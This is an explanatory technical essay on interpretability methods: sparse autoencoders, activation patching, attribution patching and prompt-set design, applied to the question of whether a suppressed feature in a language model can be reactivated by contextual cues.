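# Activation patching as a test of whether suppressed features can be reactivated by context

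## What is a suppressed feature, and what would it mean to reactivate it?

In research on neural networks, a feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as that a passage is about knives or that a word starts with S. A feature can be silent in one context and active in another. Activation patching tests what a feature does by copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. Much of the interest in silent features comes from AI safety. Developers tell or train a model to avoid a topic, then check the result by reading its answers. Ramnauth and Scassellati warn in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) that if the concept is still present inside the model, a small disturbance or a reworded request may bring it back.

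### Layers, the residual stream and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and notes that a single attention or MLP layer typically supplies only a small fraction of it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

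Each component of the model adds its output to a running sum, so a later attention head can suppress a feature by adding roughly the reverse of the vector an earlier head added. The two vectors then sum to nearly zero.

Most work in this area assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. The name for the assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, and Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write it as

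x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where x is the activation vector, b a constant, each d the direction of one feature, and each f a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that feature is present. A model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. A strong feature therefore leaks a little into the readings of its neighbours, an effect that researchers call interference. The hypothesis is also incomplete. Bolik and colleagues point to earlier work that found circular and helical structures in transformers, which no single direction captures.

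### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find them. It takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is a latent, and it begins by computing a pre-activation:

p = w · x + b

Here w is the latent's own weight vector and b its own bias. The dot product w · x is large when x points strongly along w. A threshold θ then decides whether the latent fires:

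z = p if p > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

From the latents that fired, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

where m is the number of latents, each d is a latent's decoder direction and c is a constant. Training rewards a reconstruction x̂ close to x and charges a penalty for every latent that fires, so most of the z values stay at zero.

This threshold rule is the JumpReLU of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*. Older autoencoders used a plain ReLU, which lets every positive pre-activation through. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that the pre-activation is low when a feature is absent but not always negative, so a plain ReLU can give a positive latent for an absent feature. A positive threshold sets these low values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The latent therefore jumps at the threshold. With θ = 2, a pre-activation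 of 1.9 gives a latent of 0, and one of 2.1 gives 2.1. Lieberum and colleagues used this design for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each with between about 16,000 and a million latents.

A common alternative is TopK. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps the k largest latents at each position and sets the others to zero. A latent can therefore drop to zero with its own pre-activation unchanged, because others rose above it. So when a TopK latent drops to zero in a new context, that is weaker evidence of suppression than when a JumpReLU latent does.

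A latent is one unit of the autoencoder, whereas a feature belongs to the model. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" to keep the two apart, though many papers use the terms interchangeably. A latent with a neat description is easy to mistake for a feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that identifying which latents fire with features of the model takes further evaluation.

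### Why a latent can read zero

Suppose a latent that usually fires on text about knives is zero at some position. The simplest explanation is that the model has no such feature, and the latent's apparent meaning came from a careless reading of a few examples. Finding other inputs on which the latent reliably fires is some evidence against this. We could also wrongly conclude that the model lacks a feature because the autoencoder has no working latent for it. Gao and colleagues found that, without preventive steps, up to 90% of latents could be "dead", meaning that they had not fired in 10 million tokens. With preventive steps, 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest autoencoder were dead.

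The knife latent is usually silent because nothing in the input relates to knives. A paragraph on tax law leaves it at zero, but we wouldn't call the feature suppressed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines the public TopK autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, along with several others. In the Pythia-70M autoencoders, 16 of 32,768 latents fire at each position, and most of the rest are presumably silent because the input is unrelated to them.

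The more interesting case is when the input does point to knives but other components suppress the feature. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* recounts an example of suppression from Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for a "known entity" suppress a default refusal response. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a somewhat different mechanism. The directions they studied disrupt the attention of later heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the final token, so the facts do not arrive and nothing has to subtract them.

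A latent may also be just below its threshold. Li calls the distance between a latent's pre-activation and its threshold the margin, and finds that the silent latent closest to its threshold often has a very small margin. Almost any change to the input, regardless of its content, could activate such a latent. This threshold effect is the main alternative explanation when a particular cue appears to reactivate a feature.

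Bolik and colleagues partly answer how often each of these happens. They compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" with versions that add an adjective, such as "yellow". Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents that fired on the noun in the plain prompt did not fire on it in the longer one, which is surprising because the noun still applies. They then sorted the lost latents' pre-activations into near-zero values (no further from zero than the threshold) and clearly negative ones, which they read as stronger suppression. Among lost latents that had been active in earlier layers, around 80% were near zero on the noun and only a few were negative. They interpret this to mean that the latents had been removed, and that no negative component was holding them down.

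A pre-activation is the sum of contributions from upstream components, so a value near zero does not show that nothing pushed the feature down. If one head contributes +3 and another contributes −3, the result is zero, just as it would be if neither had contributed anything. A clearly negative value is a reason to suspect an active push, though interference could also produce it. To tell whether there was a push, a researcher has to separate the contributions of the upstream components.

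The autoencoder itself can also produce a misleading zero. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder that fires on most words starting with S but is zero on "short", although the model can spell "short". A second latent, specific to the word "short", fires instead and carries some of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this second latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of it. So the model was using the feature even though the feature's own latent was zero. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

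### Which of these counts as suppressed

In another case, the latent is nonzero, but later layers keep the concept out of the text. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the hypothetical example of a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model never uses the word, but a representation of knives may still be active in its middle layers and draw the description towards cutting boards and chopping.

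A feature is suppressed if other components reduce its activation, or if it is active but later layers keep it out of the output. In both cases, the model has the feature and something holds it back in that context. A feature is not suppressed if the model lacks it, if the input contains no evidence for it, or if another latent has absorbed it. A latent just under its threshold counts as suppressed only if there is evidence that something is keeping it there.

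Published work uses the term "suppression" more loosely. Ramnauth and Scassellati use it for the instruction to avoid a concept, whatever that instruction does inside the model. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, use it for training that silences one output of a small network, a lasting change to the weights that does not depend on context. Bolik and colleagues use it for a negative pre-activation. A result about one of these may not apply to the others.

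A contextual cue is text that points to a concept through association, setting or format without naming it. In the kitchen example, "chopping board" and "the chef diced the onions" are cues for knives. The instruction "do not mention knives" is not a cue because it contains the word, and a knife latent that fires after it may just be responding to that word. An indirect prompt must rely on cues alone, as some of Ramnauth and Scassellati's material does. For the target "white bear", they have aliases such as "polar bear", but also the description "large mammal living in arctic regions" and a request to describe an arctic environment.

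### Reactivation is two claims

Context has reactivated a feature if a previously inactive latent now fires and its firing changes the output. Each condition needs its own evidence, most of which comes from three tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the model's activations, often in the form σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or some neutral value, to see what changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations at a chosen strength.

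A probe can show that information about knives is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Ablation gives evidence about whether the model uses it. Steering shows what a direction can do when someone forces it, perhaps far beyond its normal range, but not what it does when a cue activates it.

In practice, one claim is often true without the other. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores latents in two Gemma 2 models on input and output, using a list of the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much the listed tokens rise in probability and rank when researchers artificially increase the latent's activation on a neutral prompt. Few latents scored high on both. Those in the first half of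 the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. One latent that fires on the word "primary" scored 0.82 for input and almost zero for output. Steering with it did little until the strength was so high that the model kept repeating "school". If a contextual cue activated a latent like that, the first claim would be true and the second probably false, at least if the second is about directly promoting the listed tokens.

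Even the first claim requires more than a rise in activity. Samanta and colleagues trained a toy network to report 16 properties through a hidden layer of only four numbers, and then trained it to stop reporting one of them, B. In their main comparison, B and another property, A, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. They measured recovery with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen input with B gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Restoring a single bias to its old value raised AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. They also replaced B's pre-activation with its absolute value. This increased the output too, but in all 100 networks the output responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone. Someone who tested only inputs containing B might have mistaken this for recovery. The kitchen example needs the same check. If the knife latent fires on the kitchen prompt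 and also on an equally unusual prompt about tax law, it has not responded to knives.

For the second claim, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, describe a form of ablation. They run the model twice from the layer in question, once with the autoencoder's full reconstruction and once with the same reconstruction minus one latent's contribution, and take the difference in logits. They use the full reconstruction as the baseline because comparing against the original activation would mix the autoencoder's reconstruction error into the result. When they repeated the test on the same latent across many contexts in Gemma 2 2B, few latents had an effect with a consistent direction. A latent that promotes knife words in a recipe may do something else in a crime story, so the ablation has to be done in the context where the reactivation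 supposedly happened.

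## How does activation patching work on a single feature?

To test a claim about reactivation, a researcher does the opposite of ablation, activating a silent feature and looking for a change in the output. Unlike steering, activation patching sets the feature to a value taken from another run of the same model, so it is a value the model produces on its own.

### Two prompts and one copied activation

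The procedure starts with two similar prompts that lead to different outputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the pair "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which differ only in the landmark. The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and stores its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt (the target run) and records the output. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP at the landmark's last token, with the stored value from the source run. All later layers then compute from the altered activation.

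The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". It should be positive in the source run and negative in the target run. To compare results across prompts, researchers divide the change by the whole gap between the two runs:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source run's value. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the source run, −3 in the target run and −1 after the patch. The effect is (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25, so patching this one MLP output closes a quarter of the gap between the runs. The effect can also be negative, if the patch makes the model more confident in "Rome", or greater than 1. The measure is unreliable when the two runs' logit differences are close. If the gap is only 0.2, a meaningless shift of 0.1 gives an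 effect of 0.5. A subtle contextual cue may well produce a gap that small.

A patch can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts, because copying an identical activation changes nothing. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source prompt, the patch would show where the model represents the language instead of the landmark. For the knife feature, a cooking scene and a paragraph on tax law would make a poor pair, because the copied activation would carry information about cooking, storytelling and the indoors as well as knives. Two kitchen scenes that differ only in whether someone is chopping would be better. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. If a cue adds a whole sentence, the researcher has to decide which position to copy from and which to overwrite.

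### Denoising and noising

Researchers often call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". In denoising, they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation is needed to keep the behaviour. To denoise with the knife latent, they would copy its active value into a kitchen scene without the cue and check whether words about knives become more likely. To noise with it, they would copy its inactive value into the scene with the cue and check whether those words become less likely.

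Denoising and noising the same component can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. In the AND circuit, the behaviour occurs only if components A and B both have their clean values. Denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. In the OR circuit, one clean component is enough, so denoising A restores the behaviour, while noising A does nothing because B is still clean.

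| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | no effect | breaks the behaviour |
| A OR B | restores the behaviour | no effect |

A model might write "knife" only when its knife feature is active and another feature indicates that a noun comes next. Copying the knife latent into a position where a verb comes next would then have no effect, even though the model uses the latent. Or the model might have two latents for knives, each strong enough to produce the word. Noising one would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. So one null result is weak evidence that a feature is unused, and it is worth running the patch in both directions.

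OR circuits occur in real models. Some attention heads do little until a researcher disables another head, and then produce much of the missing effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backup heads make up for about 70% of the lost effect. A noising experiment would then still detect the original head, but would show only about a third of its true importance.

Denoising is also limited because a successful patch shows that an activation is enough from that layer onwards, but not which components produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising one component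 at a time finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already includes the effect of the head's output. To trace which components produced an activation, researchers use path patching, which copies an activation along a single connection between two components.

### What Zhang and Nanda found, and what later advice added

Early patching papers used different corrupted prompts and different metrics, and it was unclear how much this mattered. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the main options. Some earlier work had added large random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's key tokens, while other work had replaced those tokens with similar ones, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, patching the MLPs gave a clear peak around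 layer 16, which had supported the idea that the model recalls facts there. The peak was much weaker with token replacement, and across their settings it was two to five times higher with noise.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was damaging the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence came from sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name into the output. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. Under token replacement they kept this pattern with the two names swapped, but under noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the outputs of the heads that normally guide this attention, the normalised logit difference returned to 1.04 with token replacement,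 but only to 0.49 with noise. They called the evidence tentative and recommended token replacement where possible.

The choice of metric also mattered. One head in the same circuit works against the right answer. With token replacement, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. This head scored −0.022, which missed the cut-off of two standard deviations from the mean. The logit difference did detect it, so Zhang and Nanda advised against using probability. I expect the same problem with suppressed features, since a component that makes a word less likely can lower its probability only slightly when the word is already very unlikely.

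Heimersheim and Nanda's 2024 guide keeps both recommendations but notes a flaw in the logit difference. The corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that breaks the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and increase the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two answers separately and comparing several metrics. They also treat denoising and noising as different experiments, whereas Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising.

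Heimersheim and Nanda are also wary of metrics with a sharp cut-off, such as whether the right answer ranks first. If many components each contribute a little, such a metric may attribute the whole effect to whichever one moves the answer past the cut-off. Probability has a milder version of this problem, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Whether the word "knife" appears in the model's text is also a metric with a sharp cut-off, so it poorly measures how much one latent contributes.

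### Copying one latent

The output of an MLP or an attention head mixes many features. To copy just one, a researcher needs a direction for it, which a sparse autoencoder can supply. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, patched sets of latents in this way. For a single latent, their formula becomes

h' = h + (z_source − z_target)·d

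Here h is the residual stream vector in the target run, d is the latent's decoder direction, and z_source and z_target are the latent's activations in the source and target runs. If the knife latent is 4 in the source run and 0 in the target run, the patch adds 4d to h and changes nothing else. If the latent is 0 in the source run, the patch subtracts z_target·d, which is ordinary ablation.

An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If ĥ is its reconstruction, the actual activation is

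h = ĥ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance in their autoencoders for Pythia-70M. That may sound harmless, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

It might seem natural to edit the latent, decode all the latents and pass the result to the next layer. But this gives

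h' = ĥ + (z_source − z_target)·d

which changes the latent and deletes ε at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the latent's own effect is to raise the logit difference by 0.5, and that deleting ε lowers it by 1.5. If the two effects simply add, the researcher sees a drop of 1.0 and concludes that a helpful latent is harmful. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues avoids this by starting from h, so ε stays in place. Hoang and colleagues' comparison of two reconstructions avoids it too, but it measures the latent in a model that is already running on altered activations.

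The patch leaves the error ε unchanged, but ε may contain part of the knife feature that no latent captures. In that case, patching the latent understates the feature's effect. Marks and colleagues address this by treating the error as another component and measuring its effect separately.

A patch can be too small to activate a latent that something is actively suppressing. The size of the patch is calculated from z, which is 0 for every pre-activation below the threshold, however negative. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the latent's pre-activation in the target run is −3. Adding 4d raises the pre-activation by 4(w · d), or by 4 if w · d is 1, as it is in the autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues. The new pre-activation is 1, so z is still 0 after the patch. A researcher who wants to reproduce the source run's state can check for this by running the encoder on h'. Without that check,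 a null result may only mean that the patch was too small to overcome the suppression.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their method on Pythia-410M, with sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced Bob with another name, stored the latents from that run, and copied a growing number of them into the original run at layer 11. They measured success by the KL divergence between the patched model's next-token probabilities and those from the run with the other name. They needed to patch fewer latents than principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and to change the activations less. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The result supports using latents as reasonably precise units for patching, but it is weaker evidence about what any single latent does, because they patched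 sets of latents selected for this task.

### Scanning thousands of latents

Each patch needs its own pass through the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, so testing them one by one is infeasible. Searching many layers and positions for a reactivated latent can also require too many passes.

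Attribution patching replaces the separate passes with an estimate. The researcher computes the gradient g, which describes how much the metric m would change for a tiny change in each component of h in the target run. The estimated effect of patching a latent is then

score = (z_source − z_target)·(d · g)

where d · g is the change in the metric per unit of the latent. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to provide such estimates for every component on a pair of prompts. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) works in roughly this way: its method collects gradients for the residual stream, then scores the latents and the reconstruction errors together.

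A latent at zero in the target run still gets a score, because its decoder direction d exists whether or not the latent fires, and d · g gives the effect of adding a little of that direction. If the knife latent is 4 in the source run and 0 in the target run, and d · g is 0.5, the score is 2. Taking the gradient through the encoder instead would give zero, because a small change to a pre-activation far below the threshold leaves the latent at zero. This method needs a pair of prompts. Marks and colleagues also have a single-prompt version, which estimates the effect of setting each latent to zero, so a latent already at zero scores zero.

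The estimate assumes that the effect keeps growing at its initial rate, which is often wrong for large changes. Suppose raising a latent by t changes the logit difference by 0.5t − 0.05t². The estimate is 0.5t. At t = 1, the estimate is 0.5 and the true effect is 0.45. At t = 4, the estimate is 2 and the true effect is 1.2, so a change four times as large makes the error sixteen times as large. Switching a silent latent on to full strength is a large change, so the latents of most interest here may get some of the least reliable scores.

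Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinear processing in later parts of the network. Curvature at the patched component itself had almost no correlation with the curvature that mattered, and corrections based on it made the estimates worse than no correction at all. They propose a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |estimate|)

where δ is the change made by the patch and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The numerator, divided by 2, is the size of the main term that the estimate leaves out. When R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. In the example above, R is 0.1 at t = 1 and 0.4 at t = 4. They also add the missing term back, in several small steps if the change is large, which reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. However, they left the additional curvature from an autoencoder's own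 threshold to future work.

That threshold matters when the metric is the activity of latents in the next layer. Li removed one latent at a time in Pythia-70M and predicted the resulting changes in the next layer's TopK autoencoder. The standard first-order method assumes that the same latents stay active, so it misses every latent that switches on or off. Its median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Keeping the same gradients but reselecting the top latents reduced the error to 0.121. When Li only scaled the latent to 0.9 of its value, few latents switched and both methods had small errors. On a test of subject–verb agreement, however, reselecting gave worse predictions of the model's output than the standard method.

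The estimate can also miss important components. If a later attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes barely affect it and the gradient is close to zero, although a large change might redirect the head. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases and fixed them by recomputing the attention exactly. They also found components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, so a small error in one makes the total look negligible.

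Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the target and source values. Marks and colleagues used ten points, after finding that the simple estimate was accurate for most latents and error terms but too low in the earliest layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same averaging, along with relevance patching, a newer method that replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

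Estimated effects still need to be checked with real patches. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components by their estimated effects and then patching the top ones, which catches latents with scores that are too high. A latent with a score wrongly near zero would not be checked this way, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the ranking has missed.

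### Latents copied from chain-of-thought runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, used latent-level patching to compare chain-of-thought and plain prompts for the same problems. Chain-of-thought prompting encourages a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. The chain-of-thought prompt put three worked examples before the problem, and the plain prompt contained only the problem.

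Chen and colleagues used two models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-2.8B with 32. For each model, they trained separate autoencoders for chain-of-thought and plain prompts, using the residual stream at layer 2 at the last token of the prompt. The autoencoders had dictionary ratios of 4 or 8, which normally means 4 or 8 latents per dimension of the residual stream. The team ranked the latents by how much their activations differed between the two runs, then copied the activations of the top K from the chain-of-thought run into the plain run, with K between 2 and 128. They measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer over up to 1,000 problem pairs.

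| Model | Dictionary ratio | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 4 | above +2.5 at K = 2, then falling to about +1.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 8 | above +3.2 at K = 2, then settling at about +2.4 |
| Pythia-70M | 4 | no gain, then a decline to about −8 |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | below zero throughout, with a low of about −3 |

If these are natural logarithms, a change of +2.5 makes the correct answer about twelve times as likely. With K fixed at 20, most problems improved in the larger model. In the smaller one, gains and losses were about equally common, and some of each were as large as 30.

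The difference between the models is substantial, but I don't think it is good evidence about individual latents. As a control, Chen and colleagues also copied randomly chosen latents, and in the larger model these often helped more than the top-ranked ones. They conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active latents. That may be right, but their method doesn't rule out other explanations.

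The reconstruction error, ε, matters most. Chen and colleagues decode the patched latents and pass the result to the next layer, and their formula leaves out ε. If their baseline is the ordinary plain run, every patched result includes the effect of deleting ε. A patch with K = 0 would have measured that effect by itself, but their curves start at K = 2. They also trained separate autoencoders for the two prompt types and describe no step for matching the latents. If each run went through its own autoencoder, there is no reason for latent 17 to represent the same thing in both autoencoders.

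Even a perfect patch would have transferred more than the effects of reasoning, because the two prompts also differ in length and format. At the position Chen and colleagues patched, the model had not yet written any reasoning of its own. The worked examples might only make the model more likely to output a number, which would raise the log-probability of the correct number but also of many wrong ones. Measuring the logit difference between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one would have helped to distinguish this effect from reasoning.

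Patching in the opposite direction, from the plain run into the chain-of-thought run, had little effect overall in Pythia-2.8B. One interpretation is an OR circuit, in which the copied latents can help produce the answer but the model can also produce it without them. In Pythia-70M, with a dictionary ratio of 8, patching in the plain run's latents raised the log-probability by about 3 at K = 2, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they lack something the chain-of-thought latents provide.

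The comparison between the models is also confounded by depth, because layer 2 is about a third of the way through Pythia-70M but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B. The 2025 preprint described the difference in results as a "scale threshold". In the version published at AAAI, Chen and colleagues describe it more cautiously as a contrast between these two scales. They also did not test whether anything was suppressing the copied latents in the plain runs. The latents may have been inactive there only because the plain prompt had no worked examples to activate them.

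## How are features that go silent in a context found?

To show that a context silences a feature, a researcher needs a latent that fires on some input but stops firing in that context. The researcher also has to show that the context is the cause, because a change of wording, an extra adjective or a quirk of the autoencoder can also stop a latent from firing.

### Five sets of prompts

A test of the knife feature needs at least five sets of prompts, with sentences like these:

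| Set | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mention | "The chef sharpened the knife." | finding latents that respond to knives |
| Indirect cue | "The chef diced the onions." | testing whether association alone activates them |
| Matched neutral prompt | "The chef tasted the onions." | a baseline for the cue |
| Unrelated cue | "The nurse checked the fever." | testing whether a hint at any other object works as well |
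| Near-miss | "The driver diced with death." | testing whether the cue word works without the concept |

If the knife latent fires on "diced the onions" but not on "tasted the onions", the word "diced" made the difference, but perhaps not because of its link to knives. The latent may respond to any sentence that hints at a tool, in which case it should also fire on the sentence about the nurse. Or it may respond to the word "diced" itself, in which case it should fire on the sentence about the reckless driver. The examples all have five words, but their token counts should match too. Each set should contain dozens of sentences. The researcher runs each sentence twice, once alone and once inside the context that supposedly silences the feature.

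Many latents fail when tested on near-misses. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, which earlier work had often taken as a sign of a reasoning feature. They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text without any reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No latent met all of the team's criteria for a reasoning feature.

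If the silencing context also changes the wording of a sentence, a latent tied to particular words will drop to zero even though nothing has suppressed it. Direct mentions of a concept should therefore use several wordings, such as "blade" and "cleaver" as well as "knife".

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why autoencoders learn latents for words. They model an activation as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over many directions. In their idealised autoencoder, a sparsity penalty λ shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. Suppose a and b are both 1 and g is spread over 100 directions, so that its coefficients are typically around 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.8, while about 95% of the small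 coefficients become zero. Real autoencoders only approximate this, and the team presents the model as motivation for the experiments.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, measured the problem for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue word "wait" but no backtracking, and a text can describe a change of plan without that word. After they removed such cues from reasoning texts, two conventional autoencoders, which read one token at a time, detected under 5% of the backtracking. An autoencoder trained on average activations over spans of 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%. Averaging has a drawback for patching, though, because it hides which token carried the information.

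Even a good description of a latent does not predict exactly when the latent will fire. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B and write prompts for each, some that fit the description and some that narrowly missed it. On average, 87% of the fitting prompts activated the latent, and 80% of the near-misses left it inactive. These figures rose to 94% and 93% after the system revised its descriptions. With the original descriptions, about one fitting prompt in eight failed to activate its latent even without a suppressing context.

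### Choosing latents on one set, testing them on another

In an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, some may look like knife features by chance. If one unrelated latent in a thousand happens to fire on most direct mentions of knives and few neutral prompts, about 16 will pass this test. Each has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of passing again on fresh prompts, so probably none will. A real knife latent should pass both times, though usually by a smaller margin the second time, since some luck helped it rank highly the first time.

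Ma and colleagues rank latents by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. If the knife latent averages 6 on direct mentions and 2 on neutral prompts, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, d is 1. By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a latent with large but erratic activations from ranking first.

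The second set must differ in more than its names and verbs. If "chopping board" appears in both sets, a latent for chopping boards will pass both. It is better to split the prompts by cue, for example by choosing latents with scenes of carving and slicing and testing them with scenes of whittling. Similarly, Chanin and colleagues trained their first-letter probes on 80% of the tokens and ran all their tests, including those on autoencoders, on the other 20%.

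If a researcher selects latents that are zero under an instruction to avoid knives and positive once a cue is added, the selection guarantees the finding that the cue reactivated them. It also favours latents near their thresholds. It is safer to choose latents using direct mentions of knives, then fix the set and any cut-offs before running the cue prompts.

### Why every token position matters

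A latent has a separate value at each token, and the information it represents can move between tokens. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling task, Gemma 2 2B initially represents a word's first letter at the word's token. After layer 17, attention has moved this information to the end of the prompt, and ablating latents at the word's token has little effect. A researcher who looked only at that token in a late layer might conclude that the model had stopped using the feature.

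Ma and colleagues summarise each text by the latent's highest activation at any token, which catches a latent that fires only once. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain an activating token, so the prompts need matched lengths. The maximum also discards the token's position, which is needed for patching later, so it is better to store the activation at every token and calculate the maximum afterwards.

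The researcher should store pre-activations too, because a zero alone doesn't show how far the latent was from firing.

### What an adjective does to a noun

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak's study, already mentioned for its lost latents, provides a baseline for how often latents go silent in ordinary sentences. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting from a noun and adding up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the frame "This is a …" and recorded which latents fired on the noun. If the noun had several tokens, firing on any of them counted. The lost-latent rate for a layer is

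R = (latents that fired on the bare noun but not after k adjectives) / (latents that fired on the bare noun)

Suppose 50 latents fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel", and 30 of those still fire on it in "This is a yellow shovel". The other 20 have gone silent, so the rate is 20/50, or 0.4. New latents for "yellow" do not affect the rate.

The study covered five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Typical losses ranged from 20% to 60%. They were smaller in early layers and, with a single adjective, levelled off at around 50% in deep layers. The loss rate rose by roughly 20 percent over the five adjectives, but more slowly after the second. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the previous one, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

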